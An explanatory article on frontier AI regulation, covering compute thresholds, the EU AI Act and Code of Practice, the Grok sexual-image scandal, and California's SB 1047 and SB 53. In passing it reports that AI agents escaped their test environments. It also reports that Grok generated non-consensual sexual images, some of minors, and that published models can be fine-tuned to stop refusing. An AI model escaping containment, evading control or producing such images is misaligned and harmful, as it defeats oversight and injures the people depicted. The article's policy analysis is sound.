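# Structural and deployment-level regulation of frontier AI development

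## The two kinds of rule and the stages of a model's life

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws and policies that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Few companies can build one. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments worried about dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons can regulate how companies build these models or what companies and their customers do with them.

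A *structural rule* sets standing conditions for building frontier models in general: how much computation a developer may use or must report, what data it may use, how securely it must protect the resulting model, and how fast it may develop the model. A *deployment-level rule* governs a particular decision to release, restrict, offer or use a model, such as whether a company may sell it to the public or a bank may use it to score loan applications.

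American policy debate usually presents a choice between regulating models and regulating uses. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) treat this dispute as central to the field but side with neither camp. They want statutes to cover large developers as companies. Real statutes are harder to classify than any of these labels suggests, because many are triggered at one stage of a model's life and impose their requirements at another.

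### From raw data to other people's products

Work on a model starts with data. The developer's staff and contractors gather text, images and code, mostly from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter the rest. The company decides what to include. For example, it can license a newspaper's archive, or leave out material that would teach the model something dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious.

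Pre-training comes next. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and during pre-training the developer's software adjusts them until the model predicts the data well. A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Management decides whether to start a run and how large to make it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) count this decision, along with the decision to release a model, among the few "go/no-go" decisions from which much of the risk could stem. Some developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, which then also learns something about the size of the run.

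Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. In post-training, engineers train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or reward good answers and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning), alternating this with tests until the model meets their specification. The developer decides at this stage how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training, and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone.

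Before customers see the model, employees evaluate it and try to make it misbehave (red-teaming). Often they also use it, for example to write the company's software, run experiments or help build the next model. The company alone decides how far to take this internal use, and outsiders know little about what happens at this stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when a system speeds up work on its own successor, the company labels it research even though it functions as an operational tool, so a law that exempts research may exempt it too. The paper proposes classifying a system by what it does instead, for example whether the organisation relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure.

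Companies can release a model, such as GPT-5, as part of a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for inputs and outputs. Executives choose the form of release. If they offer access through a website or programming interface, the company keeps the weights and can later restrict or withdraw the service. If they publish the weights for download, nobody can recall the copies.

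After that, decisions pass to people the developer may never meet. For example, a software firm builds a customer-service agent on the model, a hospital buys it, and a nurse types a question. The developer continues to watch for problems and issue updates, but it knows almost nothing about the hospital's patients, and the hospital knows almost nothing about the training data. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues for separating models from systems in law because different actors often handle the different stages and differ in how well they can foresee and reduce risk. According to the paper, a vague legal boundary is likely to place duties on the wrong party, on two parties at once, or on none.

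The stages also overlap in practice, and a lawmaker has to decide when one model ends and another begins. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and everything the same company does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of that same life. Small trial runs before the large run don't count.

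### Trigger and duty

Every rule has a *trigger*, the fact that brings a developer under it, and a *duty*, what the rule then requires. The two can fall at different stages of a model's life. For example, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a transparency law for frontier models, covers a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has started a training run intended to be that large. But one of the law's main duties, publishing a report on the model, falls due only when the developer makes the model available to others.

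Since trigger and duty can each lie in training or in deployment, there are four combinations.

| | Duty concerns building the model | Duty concerns releasing or using it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in training | Executive Order 14110 (United States, revoked): report a very large training run, planned or under way | SB 53: publish a report on a very large model by the time of its release |
| Trigger in deployment | California's training-data law: document the data behind a system offered to the public | A chatbot-notice rule: tell customers that they are talking to a machine |

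President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned training runs of more than 10^26 operations and about the measures they took to protect the model weights. Because the order covered planned training, a company could have to report on a model that did not yet exist. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

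California's training-data law, by contrast, applies at release but can affect how companies build. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post documentation of the data it used in training. The law does not forbid any dataset, but a developer that expects to publish this documentation has reason to keep records from the first day of data collection.

The chatbot notice is the most familiar type, and it binds the business that uses the tool, regardless of who made the model. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislatures, singled out SB 53 because it places requirements on developers, while other bills target "deployers" such as businesses that use AI tools with their customers.

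A trigger can also be a fact about the company. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to a *large frontier developer*, one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base their whole scheme on such facts, which makes their proposal *entity-based*.

Most public argument about frontier regulation concerns the *compute threshold*, which is rarely a limit, though it is often treated as one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of a quantity such as training compute. This definition does not cap the size of a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is only a rough proxy for risk, so it should serve as an initial filter, and closer evaluation of the model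 should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

The threshold that brings a developer under a law does not show when each duty applies. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, and lending it to an outside evaluator does not count. A company that trains a model above the threshold and keeps it for its own staff therefore never has to produce the release report, even if it relies heavily on the model. If it is a large developer, it must still, among other duties, publish a safety framework and regularly send a state office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

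### How to count a model's training compute

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. The total number of FLOP is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP *per second*. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

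For large language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words that make up the training text. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes roughly four more operations per parameter.

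The European Commission states the formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token, so P is the total number of parameters. Many recent frontier models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, it makes sense for P to count only the *active* parameters, because only those are used to process each token.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

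6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10^26. The model in the example uses six times the European threshold and 60 percent of the American one, so its developer falls under the European frontier duties but not the American ones. Training crosses the European threshold after about 3.3 trillion tokens, a sixth of the way through the run. A model of the same size would need more than 33 trillion tokens to cross the American threshold. By comparison, the Commission calculates that a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, uses 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/800 of the example's compute.

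A developer can also count operations from the hardware. The Commission's second formula multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second at peak, half of that in practice), the example comes to about 34 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips running for ten weeks. The two methods need different records, so a developer can use each to check the other.

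Deciding which computation counts toward a threshold is as much a legal choice as a technical one. As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes generating private synthetic data (text that another model wrote for training), even samples the developer discarded. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much computation at the time. That reason has weakened as developers have put more computation into post-training. If the developer in the example used a further 4 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning,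 the model would be exactly at the American threshold, and any more would put it over.

Honest reporting matters more than precise estimates. The Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent, and an error of that size would still leave the example between the two thresholds. Heim and Koessler list external verification among the advantages of using compute, since a cloud provider could confirm how much a customer used. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has set up an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run, so for now regulators depend largely on what the company tells them.

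### Early measures and late harms

Training compute is a crude measure, and how well it tracks danger is disputed, but a regulator might accept it because it is available earlier than any other. A developer has to reserve chips months ahead, so it knows the approximate size of a training run before the run begins. The European Commission expects developers to make the estimate then and to notify it within two weeks if the model will cross the threshold. Koessler and colleagues rate a model's tested capabilities as a better guide to risk than compute, but testing can't start until there is a model to test. They think direct estimates of risk would be better still in theory, but are too unreliable to depend on. The number of users is known only after release. By then a published model can't be recalled, and an unpublished one may have been exposed to theft for months.

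Regulators cannot tell from training figures, however, what someone will do with the trained model. Researchers once took MegaSyn, a tool that designs molecules for new drugs, and reversed its goal so that it looked for the most toxic compounds instead of the least. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. Specialised scientific models of this kind can also need so little training compute that a general threshold would not cover them. Cybersecurity raises the same difficulty for general-purpose models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that limits on harmful hacking can slow defenders who search for the same software flaws to repair them. An attacker and a defender may give the same model nearly identical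 requests and differ only in the setting in which they use it.

Some critics conclude that regulators should start from the setting in which a model is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that strict compute thresholds could hold back large, low-risk models for climate science or public health, though it would still use compute as a prompt for closer scrutiny. *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies a narrower gap. Every threshold regime it compares bases its duties on training compute, and none bases them on inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. Developers can now get more capability during inference by letting a model work longer on a problem, which does not increase its training compute.

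Both kinds of rule leave companies a good deal of freedom. If the whole framework of rules were fair, could a developer do as it liked within it, as one reading of the political philosopher John Rawls suggests, or would it still be responsible for harms that the rules failed to prevent? How much of that freedom could it claim while the framework is still incomplete?

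## The European Union's AI Act, which regulates models and uses separately

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains both kinds of rule. One chapter covers general-purpose models and the companies that build them. Other chapters cover AI systems, the products people use, with requirements that depend on what the product is for. The Act calls a company that puts a model or system on the market under its own name a *provider*, and an organisation that uses a system in its work a *deployer*. One firm can have several roles at once. OpenAI, for example, is the provider of both its GPT models and ChatGPT, and has separate duties for each.

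### Which models pose systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, mostly documentation. Heavier duties apply to providers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market. Only a handful of companies made such models at the end of 2024, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

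Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators are supposed to establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. Crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them, which the provider can contest. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider has to show, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. The provider submits its arguments when it notifies the Commission of the model, and the Act treats successful challenges as exceptions.

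The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, starting with the technical ones: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the compute. Other criteria concern the model's reach. For instance, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the Union have access to it. How widely a model is deployed can therefore help to subject its developer to duties on how it builds and secures its models.

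Since a "teacher" model's compute doesn't count toward the threshold, a developer can pass much of a large model's capability to a smaller one that stays under 10^25 FLOP. If nobody has tested the smaller model's capabilities, only designation can bring it into the systemic-risk class.

### What counts as a general-purpose model, and who counts as its provider

The Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rule of thumb that a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The draft had set the figure at 10^22. Mondaq's *Commission Seek AI Guideline Guidance* (2025) quotes the Commission's preliminary view that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality but the best available measure for legal certainty.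 The small language model in the Commission's example, trained with 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, would have exceeded the draft threshold but is below the final one.

Thousands of companies modify models that others trained, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which hardly any of them could afford. If a company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. In the example above, this would lower the threshold by a factor of six.

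A company that modifies a model enough to trigger the Act's duties has to document only its own changes if the model is an ordinary one. If it modifies a systemic-risk model, it takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

This rule protects small firms and keeps responsibility with the laboratory that did most of the work. But it is less suited to the ways people make models more dangerous. Someone can download a published model and train it to stop refusing harmful requests using far less than a third of the original compute, so the guidelines would not treat that person as a provider of the altered model.

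### What model providers must do

Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including through organised attempts to make them misbehave; assess and reduce the risks; record and report serious incidents; and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

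These articles are mild structural rules. They set out what a developer must check and protect, but they don't cap the size of a model or require permission to start training, so the developer still decides whether to build it.

The Act is also not entirely clear about when these duties begin. Article 2(8), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and the Commission expects to be notified before training is finished.

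The two positions are compatible for a model that the company later sells in Europe, because much of the required safety work must happen before release. They conflict for a model that the company uses only internally. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law and guide its interpretation, exempts purely internal use only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to write the code of its public chatbot might not qualify for this exemption, but nobody has settled the question.

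### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and a company could satisfy its wording in many ways. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models.

A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for managing risk and applies it to each model. It must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, then tests the model against that level. If the risk is too high, the company promises not to develop the model further or release it until it has reduced the risk. It also sends a report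 on the model to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies.

The promise to stop is stronger than anything in Article 55. But each company sets its own level of acceptable risk, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta still has the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

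*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, states in its recitals that codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity. A company that signs the Code can point to it as evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still disagree.

### Prohibited and high-risk uses

The Act regulates uses according to the harm they could cause, regardless of compute. Since February 2025 it has banned eight practices, which Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists. They include social scoring, reading employees' emotions by webcam, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or elderly people, and (with exceptions) live facial recognition by police in public places. An employer that monitors its staff's moods breaks the law whether it uses a frontier model or a small program from ten years ago. Another of the eight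 bans covers tools that indiscriminately scrape faces from the internet to create recognition databases, and is closer to a rule on building than on use.

The tier below the banned uses is the *high-risk* class, which is legal under conditions. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which covers sensitive fields such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Systems in these fields can be exempt if they pose no significant risk, but the provider must document why.

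The system's provider has most of the duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must use the system as instructed and supervise it, and some deployers must assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.

If a software firm builds a loan-scoring tool on a general-purpose model and sells it to a bank, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system and the bank is its deployer. The model's developer is neither, but the firm needs information about the model to assess its own product. Article 53 entitles the firm to information on the model's capabilities and limits. Article 25 also requires the developer and the firm to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source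 tools other than general-purpose models are exempt from this requirement.

If the bank instead turns an ordinary chatbot into a loan scorer, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker must then hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. The July 2026 amendments listed these duties and made breaches punishable by fines. They also kept an exemption for companies that clearly specify that customers may not turn their systems into high-risk ones.

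Article 25 doesn't apply yet, because the same amendments postponed the part of the Act that contains it. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those inside other products, as Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* reported. They now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities responsible for enforcement were late.

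The delay gives companies sixteen more months, or twelve for product components, to launch systems that may never have to meet the requirements. A type of system already on the market when the requirements take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

| Part of the Act | Trigger | Who must comply | Maximum fine (the higher figure, for large companies) | In application |
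|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The model is general-purpose and on the EU market | Model provider | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Models with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) or designation | Model provider | €15 million or 3% | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| High-risk systems | A listed purpose, or a safety role in a regulated product | Mainly the system's provider, partly its deployer | €15 million or 3% | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
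| Prohibited practices | The practice itself | Provider, deployer or both | €35 million or 7% | Since February 2025; sexual images since December 2026 |

### The sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Grok produced millions of them, according to The Record's *European Council includes nudification ban*. The images spread worldwide, and some showed minors. In January 2026, the Commission opened a formal investigation of X and Grok.

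It did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. That law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks that arise from their design and use, as Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains. The duty applied to X because of the size of its audience, regardless of how xAI had trained Grok.

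The AI Act's rules on uses did not help, because none of the eight bans covered such images and image generators are not on the high-risk list. *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, a Portuguese government notice, reports that the Commission's annual review of the bans later identified a potential gap here. A duty to label deepfakes was due to apply from August 2026, but labelling an image does little to help the person shown in it.

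The model duties arguably should have mattered. The Commission counts risks to fundamental rights among systemic risks, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the Code, so one could argue that it had to foresee mass abuse of this kind and reduce the risk before release.

But systemic risks are by definition specific to the most advanced models, and people have been making fake nudes with far weaker software since about 2017. The compute presumption also applies to each model separately, and a chatbot can pass an image request to another, much smaller model. Finally, the Commission could not yet enforce any of the model duties in January 2026. The failure was in a product feature that let ordinary users alter photographs of strangers without adequate filters. A developer could have thoroughly tested whether the underlying model helped with weapons or hacking without learning anything about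 this failure.

### The ban that applies from December 2026

Virkkunen was not convinced at first that Europe needed a new ban. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince European Commission* reports that she thought existing laws, starting with the Digital Services Act, were already enough to secure a degree of compliance. Members of the European Parliament disagreed. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member and one of the ban's architects, thought the Commission had lacked the tools and perhaps the determination. He told Entrevue (*Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026) that he wanted to ban the technology itself instead of reprimanding platforms.

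Parliament and the member states' governments each added a ban to an amending bill already under negotiation. In an April note to national delegations, the Council of the European Union (2026) recorded their agreement to frame the ban narrowly so that it would not cover harmless systems. They reached a deal in May, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider may not market such a system if this is its intended purpose. For all other systems, the ban applies only if both of these conditions are met:

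1. The system's design, training, capabilities or user-facing features make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

A chatbot that undresses strangers in images whenever an ordinary user asks would meet both conditions. Its provider could no longer defend it by pointing to its many innocent uses. That defense was the main difficulty with treating Grok as a "nudification" app.

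The prohibition is a deployment-level rule because it applies to marketing or using the system. The recitals expressly leave providers free to develop the technical capability. But the safeguards listed in the same law include data cleaning and refusal training, which both take place while a company builds a model. A firm that buys a model with neither has to rely on filters or choose a different supplier. The ban could therefore change how developers train image models, even though it doesn't regulate training itself.

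The ban has gaps. It covers only images that reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover a realistic picture that puts a clothed woman into a bikini, which was a common request to Grok during the scandal. The Act also doesn't impose a deployer's obligations on private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the person who types the request may instead be liable under criminal law. EU law already requires member states to criminalise making such images and sharing them publicly.

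Enforcement is likely to be easier against Grok than against small apps. The AI Office has sole authority over systems built into very large platforms, and over systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also made the underlying model. Grok on X falls into both categories. National authorities are usually responsible for an app that a small firm builds on another company's model, and they may struggle to act against a firm outside the Union.

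The Commission therefore started with the companies through which such apps can spread. On the day the ban took effect, it used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent this, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies don't yet have final official guidance on what counts as an adequate safeguard. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue that the ban should at least force large companies to think harder about protective measures, which seems a fair estimate for now.

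### The Commission's powers over model providers

The model duties had been law for a year before anyone could enforce them, so during that year the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to a similar offer by then, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

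On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, to evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient, and to impose fines. Fines for inadequate safety measures can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This is a form of *blocking power* over the model's availability in Europe, but it does not allow the Commission to halt a training run outside Europe.

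In late August, within a month of gaining its new authority, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives more than thirty for the copyright group.) The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. The safety questions covered security, independent outside evaluation, and monitoring after release, and the Commission enclosed guidance on how to conduct outside evaluations.

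A request is a preliminary step and doesn't establish a violation. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. It was also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, which suggests that it gained the legal right to evaluate them before it had the technical ability.

Virkkunen has said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This is product-safety reasoning, and it suits a law that applies mainly once a product reaches customers. It is less useful when the danger arises during laboratory testing.

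### Whether the threshold can keep up

The Commission can change the Act's compute threshold without a new statute. This is the usual reply to critics who say the Act is too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly, a complaint that a figure fixed in 2024 seems to illustrate well. Article 51(3) empowers the Commission to amend the threshold by *delegated act*, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for longer. The Commission can use the same power to add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could respond, at least in part, to the complaint that the Act ignores inference compute.

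The European Commission appears never to have amended the threshold. The July 2026 amendments kept its power to do so but did not change the threshold themselves, and the Commission's online guide to the provision, *Article 51*, still gives 10^25 FLOP.

It isn't clear whether the Commission should raise or lower the compute threshold. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold captures more models every year, including some well behind the leaders. That favors raising it, but developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, which favors lowering it. Rebuttal and designation let the Commission correct individual cases in either direction, which may answer the critics better than a new number would. Both depend on the AI Office having enough skilled staff to judge what a model can do.

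The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list by delegated act, but it cannot add to the list of banned practices this way, so Parliament and the governments had to legislate to prohibit the kind of images that Grok produced. The ban took effect about eleven months after the first wave of images. That is fast for European legislation, and it was possible largely because a bill to amend the Act was already under consideration.

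## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

US state laws on frontier AI cover only the largest models and their developers, unlike the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers have mostly disagreed about how much to require of these developers beyond disclosure. California's first bill, in 2024, would have required developers to take precautions before training and banned the release of models that were too dangerous, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that mainly require developers to publish how they manage risk and to report safety incidents.

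### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, and both chambers passed it in August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight.

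Some duties applied before training started. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers. It had to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write a safety protocol setting out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. A developer could not lawfully begin the run until it had met these structural rules.

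The bill also required the developer, before releasing the model or putting it to use, to assess whether it could cause critical harm and to take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally, except to train and reasonably evaluate the model itself. A company could not have used such a model to write its software or, on a natural reading, to help design a different model. It could have continued to train and test the model, and the security and shutdown duties would have been the main protection during that work.

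Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing a licence. They would have had an outside audit every year from 2026 and reported safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. If the Attorney General disagreed with a developer's judgement, he could have asked a court to order the developer to stop. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, he could also have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for repeat violations. If the compute cost $300 million, those limits would have been $30 million and $90 million.

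The bill also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether they planned to train one, and be able to cut them off.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

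These objections support different changes to the law. If small models can be dangerous, the state should cover more developers, but if the danger depends on the setting in which a model is used, the state should mostly leave developers of general-purpose models alone and regulate particular uses, as the EU does with high-risk systems.

The point about small models was sound, because the bill's $100 million cost test would have excluded a cheap model for designing pathogens, however dangerous it was. A state agency would have revised the bill's compute thresholds every year from 2027, which partly met Newsom's demand for adaptable rules, but it could not have removed the cost test.

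Newsom's point about settings is less convincing for the harms in this bill. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask for it in an ordinary chat window, which nobody would list as a high-risk environment, and only the developer can secure the weights before release. His point about everyday use is stronger, because the bill's tests and paperwork applied to the whole model even if nearly all customers used it to summarise emails. But with a threshold of $100 million, only a few very rich companies would have had to do that work.

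Courthouse News reported that Wiener called the veto a setback for people who believe that AI developers need oversight. He argued that the companies acknowledged the risks and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises. This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't settle whether size should determine when they apply.

Newsom then convened an expert group, and its 2025 report became the basis of SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, he accepted the same compute threshold that he had criticised a year earlier. The new law still applies regardless of where a model is deployed, and its heavier duties cover even fewer companies. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then require more legislation. The biggest change was to developers' duties,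 which suggests that Newsom cared more about how demanding those duties were than about the threshold.

### How SB 53 works

A company with $2 billion in annual revenue that starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be a large frontier developer from the day the run begins, because the run exceeds the compute threshold and the company's revenue exceeds $500 million.

The company must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The text in AGORA's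 *California SB 53* (2025) requires the company to describe its approach to ten topics but does not say what the approach should be. The topics include how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it responds, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights.

While employees use the new model internally, the company must send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of the resulting catastrophic risk. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The law requires summaries only of assessments the company makes, and the company's own framework determines how often and how thoroughly it makes them.

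When the company releases the model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output. Because it is a large developer, it must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The "system cards" that leading developers already publish with new models can serve as this report if they contain the required information.

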